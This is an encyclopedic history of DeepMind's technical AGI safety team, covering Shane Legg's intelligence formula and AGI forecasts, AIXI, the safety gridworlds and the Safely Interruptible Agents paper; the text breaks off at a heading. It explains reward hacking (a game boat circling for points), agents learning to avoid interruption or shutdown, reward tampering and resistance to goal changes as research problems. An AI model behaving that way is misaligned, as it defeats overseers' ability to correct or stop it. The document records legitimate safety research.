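# DeepMind's technical AGI safety team, 2016 to 2023

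## What was DeepMind's technical AGI safety team?

DeepMind's technical AGI safety team was a research group at the London AI laboratory that Google owns. It studied how very capable future AI systems might end up pursuing the wrong goals, and how to train them to avoid this. The group worked under several similar names from 2016 until April 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with another of its laboratories, and it continued inside the merged company. DeepMind had set out to build general AI from the start, so the team's members were worried about their own employer's future systems. Who started the team, whom it hired and what standing it had are therefore evidence about how well a company trying to build such systems can investigate their dangers.

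By 2024 the group's successor, the AGI Safety & Alignment team, had helped shape company-wide policy. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, called it the main team there working on technical approaches to existential risk from AI, which is the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. They also wrote that it had led Google's strategy on the Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules for testing the company's most capable models for dangerous abilities. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, described the team similarly, though by then many other Google teams shared the work on the framework. All of these writers belonged to the team, so neither description is independent.

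### DeepMind from 2010 to 2023

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Google bought it in 2014, for £400 million according to Business Insider. The founders wanted to build general systems that could learn many tasks, and they used games to measure progress. An early program named DQN learned to play 49 Atari games from only the pixels on the screen and an instruction to maximize the score, according to Google DeepMind's history of the laboratory. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, beat one of the world's best players in 2016 and made the laboratory famous.

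In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, a research group that started inside Google in 2011 and invented the Transformer, the neural-network design used in almost all large language models. Hassabis took charge of the combined unit, Google DeepMind. In the announcement to staff, *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis promised to build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly", but did not mention the technical AGI safety team.

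### Goals, rewards and alignment

People use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) in different senses. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a company post that Legg also signed, defines it as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Jan Leike, who led one of the team's subteams in 2019, described it more concretely in the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019) as a system that can do most of what a person can do with a mouse and a keyboard. Leike thought that this was a well-defined problem for reinforcement learning, except that nobody knew what the reward function should be.

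Reinforcement learning means training an agent, a program that takes a series of actions, by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the agent to maximize the total reward it can expect over time. The rule that assigns these numbers, called the reward function, defines the agent's goal, because the total reflects nothing else about what the designer wants. The rule is easy to write for an Atari game, which already keeps a score. The world outside games has no score, as Leike pointed out, so a person has to write the rule and may write a bad one.

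His example was a boat race from *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by the rival laboratory OpenAI about an agent that learned to play the computer game Coast Runners. The researchers wanted the boat to finish the course as fast as possible, but the agent's reward was the points it scored by hitting targets along the way. In a small lagoon off the course, the targets kept reappearing, so the agent circled there collecting points and never finished the race.

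DeepMind (2020) traced the fault to reward shaping, which gives an agent small rewards on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. Shaping can change which behavior earns the most reward, and it did so in the boat race. Designers can avoid this by giving every position in the game a value, called a potential, and rewarding only the change in potential from one position to the next. A boat that returns to where it started then gains nothing from the lap. But this method only helps if the designer has already stated the goal correctly, which can also be hard.

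Leike compared the circling boat to Move 37, a famous move that AlphaGo made in a game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. No human would have played it, he said, and it turned the game in AlphaGo's favor. AlphaGo's designers were delighted with the move, so strange behavior alone doesn't show that a system has gone wrong. Training an agent to copy people would probably have prevented the boat's circling, but it would also have prevented Move 37. The two cases differ in whether the behavior served the goal that people actually had, so Leike wanted better ways of communicating goals to agents.

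The problem of getting an AI system to do what its designers or users intend is called alignment. A boat going in circles harms nobody, but the team was concerned about the same mistake in a system with much broader abilities. Leike's examples included an agent that interferes with its own off switch and one that tampers with the source of its reward.

### The team's subject and its neighbors

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), an early paper from the team, turned these worries into experiments. It introduced a set of simple test environments in which an agent moves around a board of squares. Each environment has a reward function and a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures whether the agent behaved as its designers wished. An agent can therefore score well on reward and badly on performance. When the two functions differ, the designers have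 a specification problem, because they rewarded the wrong thing. When the functions agree but the agent still does badly, perhaps because its surroundings have changed since training, it has a robustness problem.

One of the problems in the set is harmful side effects. A robot told to take the quickest route across a room may knock over a vase because nobody included the vase in the reward. Other problems concern an agent that behaves differently when its supervisor is absent, and an agent that resists interruption.

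By 2019 Leike was dividing safety research into specification, robustness and assurance. Assurance covers testing, monitoring and other ways of finding out how safe a system is. He put alignment and his own work under specification.

Other groups at DeepMind also worked on safety. Leike listed research on robustness to adversarial inputs (data altered to fool a system), fairness, interpretability and the verification of neural networks. A separate machine learning safety team under Pushmeet Kohli did much of the robustness and verification work. Kohli described this work in *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. He said that a network that labels photographs with high accuracy may call a school bus an ostrich after a slight change to the image. Testing more images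 finds more such errors but can never rule them out, because the possible changes are endless.

Kohli's team instead tried to prove that small variations of an image could not fool a network. A handful of equations can enclose all of these variations, just as six flat surfaces enclose the infinitely many points inside a room. The researchers then work out what the network does to the whole set at once. If every answer in the resulting range is correct, no variation in the set can fool the network.

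Kohli called the two groups "sister teams" that shared techniques and worked very closely together. He said they differed mostly in time frame. His team dealt with failures of present systems, and the technical AGI safety team with harder problems that he expected in a few years. He named one difficulty that was unique to AGI. The designers of a system with a narrow job can describe correct behavior in a narrow vocabulary, but a system that could in principle solve any problem would need instructions in a language broad enough for all of them, and it was unclear what that language would be.

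The boundary was loose in practice. The gridworlds included tests of robustness to adversaries and to changed surroundings, which sound like Kohli's subject, and one of the AGI team's subteams looked inside neural networks to see how they reached decisions. Not every DeepMind safety paper was the team's work, and the team did not work only on alignment in the strict sense. The ethics researchers and policy staff, whom Leike also mentioned, were in separate teams.

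### Names and dates

The team went by several names, though its subject changed less. In 2016 Victoria Krakovna announced on Twitter that she had joined DeepMind's "AI safety group". DeepMind's *2017* (2017), a review of the company's year, mentioned an "established technical safety team". In 2019 Kohli and Leike both used the name "technical AGI safety team". The name still varied after the merger. 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind* introduced Shah, by then one of the team's leaders, as working on "technical AI safety".

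| Date | Name in use | Turning point |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AI safety group | Victoria Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega join, as Business Insider reported |
| October 2017 | | DeepMind launches Ethics & Society, a separate unit for the social effects of AI |
| November 2017 | | Leike and colleagues publish the gridworlds, with Legg as a coauthor |
| December 2017 | technical safety team | DeepMind describes the team as "established" |
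| June 2019 | technical AGI safety team | Wiblin and Harris publish Kohli's account of the two sister teams |
| December 2019 | technical AGI safety team | Leike describes three subteams to the Future of Life Institute |
| 2021 | | Leike moves to OpenAI |
| 2022 | Technical AGI Safety | Members advertise jobs in two subteams, the Alignment Team and the Scalable Alignment Team |
| March 2023 | Alignment Team, Scalable Alignment Team | Krakovna publishes an outline of the Alignment Team's strategy; Rohin Shah leads that team and Geoffrey Irving leads Scalable Alignment |
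| April 2023 | | Google merges DeepMind with Google Brain |

The names almost certainly refer to one continuous group. Members later dated the team to 2016 and described steady growth since, and some of the same people appear throughout. Krakovna was there in 2016 and remained there in March 2023. Tom Everitt, a coauthor of the gridworlds paper, was leading a project on the Alignment Team in 2023.

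The starting date is less certain. Krakovna wrote of joining a group, which suggests that DeepMind had one, at least in name, before she arrived. Business Insider could not establish when the company formed it. The first reported hires were in 2016, but DeepMind may have decided to have a team slightly earlier.

### Where the evidence comes from

Most of what outsiders know about the team comes from its own members. Interviews are the fullest source because they give researchers' reasons as well as a dated description of who did what, although speakers are often approximate. Leike, for example, said that the team "roughly consists of three subteams". The interviews were also friendly. The Future of Life Institute, which published Leike's, is a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, and Krakovna, his colleague at DeepMind, was one of its founders. Leike finished by encouraging listeners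 to apply for jobs. He had no obvious reason to misdescribe the subteams, so his account of them is good evidence, but an interview of this kind is unlikely to include complaints about an employer.

Hiring posts are more exact about names, roles and the division of work, because applicants had to choose which team to apply to. But their writers also wanted recruits, so any praise for researchers' freedom or the company's support for them needs confirmation from another source.

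Team members also answered questions in the comments on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum, websites where people discuss AI risk at length. These exchanges contain some of the most useful details about the team, including members' estimates of its size, though they warned that the number depends on who is counted. Outsiders also posted guesses in the same threads, so it matters who wrote each comment.

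DeepMind's own posts are reliable for dates, and they show what the company wanted the public to know. The 2017 review has one sentence about the technical safety team and a longer passage about Ethics & Society. The difference might reflect the company's priorities, or it might equally reflect that Ethics & Society was two months old and therefore news. Research papers have dates and author lists, so they show who was working together at a given time, but a coauthor was not necessarily a member of the team. Everitt, for instance, listed both DeepMind and the Australian National University as affiliations on the gridworlds paper.

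Press coverage provides little independent verification of the team's early years. Business Insider's report on the 2016 hires relied on a LinkedIn profile, a tweet and the researchers' own biographies, and DeepMind did not immediately respond to the reporter's request for comment.

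## Why did Shane Legg's idea of AGI lead to a safety team?

Shane Legg was writing about the dangers of very intelligent machines before he co-founded DeepMind. He defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, whatever those goals are. He expected machines to match human intelligence in the 2020s, and he thought that waiting until this looked likely would mean preparing too late. These beliefs gave him a clear reason to hire safety researchers at his AGI company, and he says he made the first such hire in about 2013. Most of the public alarm about AI came later, so it probably helped the team grow but is a poor explanation of why he began.

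Frontier Voices' short profile *Shane Legg* credits Legg with coining "artificial general intelligence" in conversation with the researcher Ben Goertzel, who needed a label for a book. Neither man knew that a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and security had already used the phrase.

### A formula for intelligence

In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), Legg compared the definitions of intelligence that psychologists and AI researchers had given and condensed them into one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." He then expressed this as a formula, which he and his supervisor, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, had already described in *Universal Intelligence* (2007).

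The formula is framed in terms of reinforcement learning. Legg wanted the goal to come from outside the agent, so that one agent could face many different goals. People can explain goals to each other in words, but words don't work well even with a dog, so he used reward instead. The agent has to find out for itself what earns reward. Legg capped the total reward available in any environment at 1.

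He included every environment that a computer could simulate, even those that involve chance. There are infinitely many, so he could not give them all equal weight. He favored simple ones, following Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. The complexity of an environment, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Its weight is 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves the weight. An agent's intelligence is the sum of its weighted results:

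Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. The sum runs over all the environments.

Suppose there were only two environments, with programs one bit and three bits long. (Real programs are much longer.) A specialist gets full reward in the simple environment and none in the complex one, while an all-rounder does moderately well in the first and better in the second.

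| | K | Weight | Specialist's reward | All-rounder's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple environment | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Complex environment | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The specialist wins, even though it fails completely in the complex environment. With equal weights, the all-rounder would have won with an average of 0.6 to the specialist's 0.5. The result therefore depends on the choice of weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decision making in many environments, but rejects Legg's use of Occam's razor to justify his choice of weights.

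Legg himself acknowledged the odd result that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores lower than a trivial program that can only learn to predict a string of zeros or a string of ones, because chess takes a much longer program to describe. He thought such cases arose only with artificial constructions like chess machines, since anyone who can play chess can also predict a string of zeros.

The formula also gives higher scores to agents that plan. In one of Legg's examples, an agent stands at the bottom of a playground slide. Resting earns a little reward on every turn. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down on the next turn earns over five times as much as resting for both turns. An agent that only considers its next reward never climbs, so it scores lower than one that looks two steps ahead.

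Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn the formula into a practical test. Legg listed DeepMind as his affiliation, so he was still working on the idea at the company. The paper's stated reason for the test was that researchers need a precise definition of intelligence to measure their progress toward general AI. That aim doesn't explain why DeepMind would start a safety team.

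Legg later moved toward a more human-centered standard. The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, so using a different machine changes the weights and may change the ranking of agents. In an October 2023 interview, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he told Patel that this problem remained unresolved. He thought the natural response was to emphasize the kinds of environments that people live in. He would now test for AGI with a large set of cognitive tasks that people can do, then deliberately search for ones the AI fails.

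### AIXI and the people around Hutter

Legg's formula grew out of AIXI, an idealized agent that Hutter devised in the late 1990s. Hutter built on the work of Ray Solomonoff, who in the 1960s found an ideal method for predicting a sequence of symbols. Solomonoff's method considers every program that could have produced the sequence so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and combines their predictions. The method only makes predictions, which is enough for forecasting a planet's position but not for playing chess, where a player must choose moves that affect what happens next.

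Hutter added actions and rewards. At each step, AIXI weights all the computable environments that fit its experience so far by their simplicity. It calculates the expected reward from each possible action, including rewards at later steps, and takes the best one. Then it observes the result and repeats. With small adjustments, AIXI gets the highest possible score on Legg's measure because it maximizes the same weighted sum.

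Jan Leike explained to the Future of Life Institute that nobody can build AIXI because it would have to run infinitely many programs in parallel and average their predictions. He still found it useful as a rough picture of an advanced agent that learns a model of the world and plans with it. Legg told Patel that large language models are extremely good at predicting sequences, and that in AIXI, adding search and a reward signal turns a predictor into a general agent. He thought developers would extend the models in this way.

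Even an ideal learner can make a mistake it can't recover from. Legg described an environment in which the agent's first action sends it permanently to heaven or to hell, so it can't try again after a wrong choice. For one broad class of environments in which an agent can always recover from its mistakes, he showed that a suitable universal agent eventually learns to behave optimally. He presented this as mathematics and did not connect it with AI safety, although an irreversible mistake is what people fear most from very capable systems.

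Several early members of the safety team had links to this small field. Legg and Leike both wrote their doctoral theses under Hutter, and Leike's was about AIXI. The evidence for Tom Everitt and Laurent Orseau is less direct. Everitt was affiliated with both DeepMind and the Australian National University, where Hutter was a professor. Legg thanked Orseau among his colleagues in his 2008 thesis, so the two had known each other for years, but this doesn't show that Orseau worked with Hutter. Legg, Leike, Everitt and Orseau wrote the gridworlds paper with four other researchers. Of the three researchers whose arrival Business Insider reported in 2016, only Leike had been Hutter's student.

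AIXI probably attracted people who already took AGI seriously, at a time when most academics avoided the subject, and gave them a shared way to describe it. This is an inference, but the order of events suggests that AIXI was not what made at least two of them worry about AI. Leike told the Future of Life Institute that he became interested in AGI and its safety in about 2012, through reading online, and came across AIXI afterward. Legg was predicting human-level AI several years before he began his doctorate.

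### What the formula leaves out

Legg's formula scores an agent by how much reward it collects, regardless of whether people would be pleased with how it did so. In Coast Runners, the boat that circled in the lagoon would score higher than a boat that finished the race with fewer points. A more intelligent agent, in this sense, is also better at exploiting a badly chosen reward. The team later studied this problem, so the formula can look like the origin of its work.

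That link is an inference, though Legg came close to making it himself. One objection to his formula was that the universe does not reward anybody. In people, something inside the body interprets events as good or bad, as when touching a hot object causes pain, so perhaps the reward belonged inside the agent. Legg replied that an agent in full control of its reward "could simply give itself constant maximum reward", and compared this to a person taking the perfect drug. He thought a more accurate model would include a separate goal system that judged the state of the environment and rewarded the agent accordingly, but he left it out for simplicity. Leike later listed tampering with the source of reward among the dangers of advanced AI, but in 2008 Legg was discussing it as a difficulty for his definition.

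Legg discussed the dangers of intelligent machines in the last chapter of his thesis. He quoted the statistician I. J. Good, who had argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design better machines, starting an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Legg thought such a machine would come close to having absolute power because, by his definition of intelligence, it could achieve a vast range of goals in a wide range of environments. He considered power neither good nor evil, but wrote that "power amplifies intention", so the result could be great prosperity or a nightmare.

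Legg argued that society should prepare for superintelligent machines because the chance of them was more than negligible and the consequences would be immense, though he did not claim they were certain or even probable. He added that society adapts slowly. People had debated racial and gender equality for centuries, and many places still did not accept them, so nobody should expect quick answers about intelligent machines. He mentioned a doctoral student, Nick Hay, who was examining whether the theory of AIXI could help researchers study the safety of such machines, and he hoped his own introduction to AIXI would encourage others to explore such questions. He therefore connected the theory with safety research, but not through the problem of badly chosen rewards.

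Legg kept returning to the subject after his doctorate. *Machine Super Intelligence*, Upcoming's listing for a talk he gave while working at University College London, ends its outline with the question of whether building a superintelligent machine is a good idea. In *Interview with Shane Legg*, which is undated but from about the same period, he told Despres that he would like to make a significant contribution to AI safety but was "not expecting much", because the problem was so tricky. He also wanted to invent a powerful AGI and have it make the world much better.

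Legg gave his fullest statement about the risk in 2011, when DeepMind was about a year old. For *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, Kruel emailed questions to AI researchers and posted most of their answers on LessWrong. Legg told him that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered disease close behind. Asked about human extinction, he said he didn't know how likely it was within a year of something like human-level AI: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He doubted that anyone had a good estimate. He thought prolonged human suffering was unlikely, because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would probably do it efficiently.

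Kruel also asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to build AGI. Legg called this a chicken-and-egg problem. He said researchers didn't agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level system would work, so they could not yet say how to make one safe. They could usefully study some theoretical issues, but he expected abstract analysis to be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of AGI.

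This answer helps to explain why Legg, who was so worried about AGI, would help start a company to build it and want safety researchers inside that company. But researchers might be able to study a design and satisfy themselves that it was safe before anyone built the system. Building AGI to learn how to make it safe may also bring the danger closer. When Patel raised this second objection in 2023, Legg agreed that DeepMind had probably sped up progress in AI, though he thought much of that progress would have happened before long anyway.

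Legg told Kruel that the field needed much more money but that its main problem was cultural. He expected the serious study of AGI risk to remain on the fringe until researchers expected human-level AI in their own lifetimes. He also worried that too much attention might lead companies or governments to panic secretly and start an arms race.

### Legg's forecast

By then, Legg had expected human-level AI in his lifetime for about a decade. He told Patel that he formed the belief in about 2001, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, although he had earlier said he made the prediction in 1999. Kurzweil persuaded him that computing power and the amount of data in the world would both grow exponentially for decades. This would make it more valuable to find algorithms that could use them, and better algorithms would in turn encourage investment in more computing and data.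 Legg expected that during the 2020s developers would be able to train a model on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and that this would eventually lead to AGI.

Legg's thesis made a rough estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain. The human cortex has about 10^14 connections between neurons, and neurons can fire about 100 times a second, which suggests a capacity of around 10^16 operations a second. The fastest supercomputer of 2008 performed about 10^15. Legg reckoned that even if the estimate for the brain was a hundred times too low, a sufficiently powerful computer was only ten years away. He warned that nobody would know the true requirement until a simulation produced intelligence.

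In the blog post *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, Al Fin (2009) reported that Legg expected human-level AI between 2025 and 2028, with a 90% chance of it arriving between 2018 and 2036. On 31 December 2011 Legg announced that his prediction was unchanged. He described it as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, assuming that nothing "crazy" happened, such as a nuclear war. A log-normal distribution has a long tail of late dates, which pulls the mean, or average, later than the mode, or most likely date. The median, the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, falls between the two, so on these figures it was slightly before 2028.

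He told Kruel in the same year that the chance was 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. The 2028 date agrees with his other forecasts, but the 2050 date allows for a much longer delay than the range reported in 2009. His colleagues at DeepMind knew roughly what he expected. In 2026 Hassabis recalled that Legg had predicted in 2010 that AGI would take 20 years, and said they were "pretty much on track", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*.

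Legg has hardly changed the date since. He gave Patel a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. In an interview with Hannah Fry, which Frontier Voices dates to December 2025, he gave the same odds for what he now called "minimal AGI". The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes this as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI, which could also match exceptional human achievements such as new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with the forecast and thought it was too early to say that anyone had achieved AGI, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

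The forecast is therefore still open, and whether it has stayed consistent depends partly on how AGI is defined. Legg's early posts described AGI as "roughly human level", which could mean either minimal or full AGI, and he now gives even odds for 2028 only to minimal AGI. But the team's origins depend on what he believed at the time, whether or not he was right. In 2011 he thought AGI was about as likely as not within 17 years, well within the career of a researcher he might hire.

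### Other explanations for the team

Legg told Patel that he had worried about AGI safety since well before DeepMind, and had discussed it on and off with Dario Amodei, now the head of the AI company Anthropic, whom he had known since about 2005. He said it was very hard to hire anyone to work on it in the early days. The first person to agree, in "2013 or so", had already published on AGI safety but would only work on it part-time, because he feared that giving up his other research would hurt his career. Legg did not name him.

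Legg was speaking ten years later and had an interest in presenting DeepMind as responsible from the start. He also said that the company "always had an AGI safety group", which is hard to reconcile with its first safety hire, who was part-time and joined three years after its founding. But his thesis and his answers to Kruel confirm that he held and published these views before safety could do much to improve DeepMind's public image.

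The most obvious alternative explanation is public alarm about AI. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk gave widely reported warnings that year. The first hires reported in the press followed in 2016, so the timing fits. But if Legg's date for the part-time hire is right, the work had already begun. The alarm could still explain why the team grew when it did. Once famous people were discussing the subject, researchers had less reason to fear that working on it would ruin their careers, so Legg could hire more easily. Nobody involved has confirmed this, but it fits the difficulty he described.

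DeepMind may also have wanted a safety team to attract talented people. Leike told the Future of Life Institute that people who work on alignment should be part of the project that builds AGI, and a researcher with that view would prefer a laboratory with a safety team. This may have helped DeepMind recruit by 2016, but recruitment is unlikely to have been the original motive, because in 2013 Legg had to talk a candidate into safety work.

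The case that DeepMind started the team for the sake of its reputation is weaker. A company that says it is building AGI benefits from having safety researchers to point to, and Google's promise of an ethics board when it bought DeepMind shows that such commitments were part of the company's dealings by 2014. But DeepMind publicized the team little, judging by the single sentence in its 2017 review. When Legg spoke to Patel about credibility, he meant that DeepMind's hiring and papers had made AGI safety more credible as a field.

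## How did the team form, and how was it organized up to 2020?

The team has no clear founding date, but its work first became public in 2016. That June, DeepMind researcher Laurent Orseau and a colleague at Oxford published a paper on how to interrupt an agent without teaching it to avoid interruption. By the end of the year, DeepMind had hired at least three more people for what one of them called its AI safety group. By December 2019, the group had three subteams.

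### The founding date

Legg's recollection of a part-time hire in about 2013 is the earliest sign of safety work at DeepMind. The next is a paper Orseau wrote with Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research center directed by Nick Bostrom. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, announced the paper on 1 June in *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), and the Oxford Martin School followed a week later with *Researchers collaborate with Google DeepMind on artificial intelligence safety* (2016). Orseau told the University of Oxford that the collaboration was "one of the first steps toward AI Safety research". Armstrong had already published on the subject, so Orseau may have meant the first steps by DeepMind, or by the large AI laboratories generally. He described two institutions working together and did not mention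 a safety team.

That November, Business Insider reported that DeepMind had hired Victoria Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega. In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), Leike said the team was "very small" when he applied and that DeepMind was "just building it up". All three of the company's founders interviewed him, which he called atypical. The founders may have cared a great deal about these hires, or the team may have been too new for anyone else to make them, or both.

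In January 2017, DeepMind's founders reviewed the previous year in *DeepMind's work in 2016* (Hassabis, Suleyman and Legg, 2017). The review covered AlphaGo, speech synthesis and the cooling of Google's data centers, but not the new safety researchers. It mentioned safety only as one concern of the Partnership on AI, an industry body that DeepMind had helped to found. Eleven months later, the company was calling its technical safety team "established". DeepMind therefore had the team for some time before saying much about it, which is further evidence against reputation as the main motive. The evidence isn't strong, because a company might leave three new employees out of an annual review anyway.

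Most likely, Legg had one or two people working on safety from about 2013 and DeepMind turned this work into a team during 2016, though this is an inference. Orseau's paper came out in the middle of that year, and the new recruits arrived toward the end.

Leike probably joined DeepMind in 2016, not in 2017 as some later profiles say. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* lists him among that year's hires and adds that he later moved to DeepMind. He told Wiblin and Harris that he spent about six months at the institute. A notice the institute wrote after a conference in late June 2016 still described him as its own researcher, so he must have moved in the second half of the year, and the press report narrows this to November or shortly before. The 2017 date may come from the interview with Wiblin and Harris, which was published in March 2018 and in which Wiblin said that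 Leike had "recently started working at DeepMind". The conversation seems to have taken place well before then, because Leike spoke of a 2017 paper as just released.

### Safely Interruptible Agents

Interrupting a reinforcement learning agent partway through a task can reduce its reward, which teaches the agent to avoid interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* gave the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, which matters more to its owner. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so the trip earns nothing. Ignoring travel time, a trip is worth 0.5 on average. The robot learns from these shutdowns as if they were part of the task, so it stays indoors and sorts boxes even though the owner still wants the boxes outside brought in.

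Orseau and Armstrong assumed the designer had written the correct reward function, unlike in the boat race, where the designers had chosen a bad one. They asked how to keep human interventions from distorting what the agent learns from that function.

They began by changing what an interruption is. In their scheme the button does not alter the agent's surroundings. It replaces the agent's choices for a while with a fixed set of instructions, such as to stop moving or to step back from a cliff. The agent then has to learn as though this would never happen again. Suppose that people have interrupted an agent many times. Let V be the reward it can expect from its own choices from now on, and V* the reward it could expect from the best possible choices, both calculated for a future without interruptions. In the stronger of two versions of the definition, the agent is safely interruptible if

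V* − V → 0

as time goes on. In other words, its past interruptions leave no lasting mark on its behavior.

Whether an agent meets this standard depends on how it learns. Orseau and Armstrong showed this with a tiny environment that is easiest to picture as two rooms. In room 1, action A earns a reward of 1 and takes the agent to room 2, while action B earns 0.9 and keeps it in room 1. In room 2, A also earns 1, but half the time an operator interrupts the agent and makes it take B, which earns nothing there. Reward loses half its value with each step of delay.

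Without interruptions, always choosing A is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or 2, and always choosing B is worth 1.8, so the agent should choose A. With interruptions, always choosing A is worth at most 1.75, so an agent that maximizes the reward it actually receives will learn to stay in room 1, where nobody ever interrupts it. It can learn to avoid the button this way even if it has no concept of a button.

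Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard reinforcement learning algorithms that behave differently here. Both keep a table of estimates of how much reward each action will lead to in each situation. After every step they correct the relevant entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + γ × value of the next situation)

The learning rate, α, sets how fast the estimates change, and γ is the discount for delay, which is ½ in this example. The algorithms differ only in how they value the next situation. Q-learning uses the estimate for the best action available there, whether or not the agent takes it, while Sarsa uses the estimate for the action the agent takes next.

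Suppose the table is already correct for a world without interruptions. In room 2, A is worth 2 and B is worth 1, because B earns nothing immediately and half of 2 afterward. Now the agent takes A in room 1, and the operator interrupts it in room 2. Q-learning still values the move at 1 + ½ × 2 = 2. Sarsa values it at only 1 + ½ × 1 = 1.5, because the operator made the agent take B. Staying in room 1 for one step and acting well afterward is worth 0.9 + ½ × 2 = 1.9.

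| Algorithm | Credit for A without interruption | Credit for A with interruption | Average for A | Credit for B | Choice in room 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.9 | A |
| Sarsa | 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.9 | B |
| Safe-Sarsa | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.9 | A |

Sarsa's estimates fall further as it keeps learning, but B stays ahead. Orseau and Armstrong fixed this with a small change and named the new version Safe-Sarsa. When Safe-Sarsa updates its table after an interruption, it picks an action as the agent itself would have and uses the estimate for that action instead of the one the operator imposed. They proved that Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa meet the definition and that ordinary Sarsa does not.

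The proofs require that the button sometimes fail to work, because an agent can't learn what an action leads to if people always interrupt it before it tries. The probability that the button works can rise toward certainty over time, but not too quickly. This is a drawback in an emergency button, especially because a new agent has learned the least and is the most likely to need stopping. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the probability could rise faster.

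They also addressed the argument that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. They could not use AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, as a test case because it does not reliably learn to act optimally without extra exploration. Instead, they used a related agent that Hutter had designed with Tor Lattimore. This agent goes through a list of possible worlds, adopts the first that fits everything it has observed, acts on it, and occasionally explores at random. They proved that, with minor changes, this agent is safely interruptible in a weaker sense, on average over the long run, in every computable environment that involves no chance.

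This is a valid counterexample to the claim that any sufficiently intelligent agent must resist. It is much less reassuring in practice, because nobody can build the agent, and in the proof the button works at step t with probability 1 − 1/log(t + 1). On that schedule, the button takes more than 10^30 steps to become 99% reliable.

The paper attracted more attention than a set of theorems usually does. The Future of Humanity Institute counted over a hundred media articles that mentioned it, and Demis Hassabis and Legg pinned tweets about it to their profiles. The founders were evidently happy to publicize the result, even though they left it out of their review of the year. Giving a machine an off switch is simple. Orseau and Armstrong were trying to stop the machine from learning to keep people away from the switch, but their phrase "big red button" made it easy to conclude that DeepMind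 had invented an off switch for AI.

MIRI, with which Armstrong was also affiliated, treated the result as part of a larger problem. Its researchers wanted agents to be corrigible, meaning that an agent treats itself as possibly flawed and helps people correct or replace it. Safe interruptibility covers interference with an agent's everyday actions. An earlier proposal, utility indifference, dealt with changes to its goals. An agent could therefore pass Orseau and Armstrong's test and still resist its designers' attempts to give it a new goal.

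An agent should plan for some interruptions rather than be indifferent to them. If the warehouse closes for an hour at 2 a.m. every night, the robot should avoid being halfway through the door with a box at that time. Orseau and Armstrong thought scheduled interruptions like this might need a completely different solution. They were also unsure about algorithms that adjust an agent's behavior directly, without estimating the value of each action.

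A more serious gap for a laboratory like DeepMind was that the result for Q-learning assumes a table with an entry for every situation. The company's best-known agents used neural networks because they faced far too many situations to list. The theorem does not cover DQN, the Atari program, although DQN is a form of Q-learning. Leike told the Future of Life Institute that researchers had good mathematical guarantees for tables, but that "all bets are off" once an algorithm has to approximate the values. Simple approximations can fail even in some environments with only two situations.

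One response was to run tests. "AI Safety Gridworlds", which Leike, Orseau and colleagues published in November 2017, included a test for safe interruptibility. Researchers could now observe whether an agent avoided interruption, even if they could not prove anything about it.

### The first members

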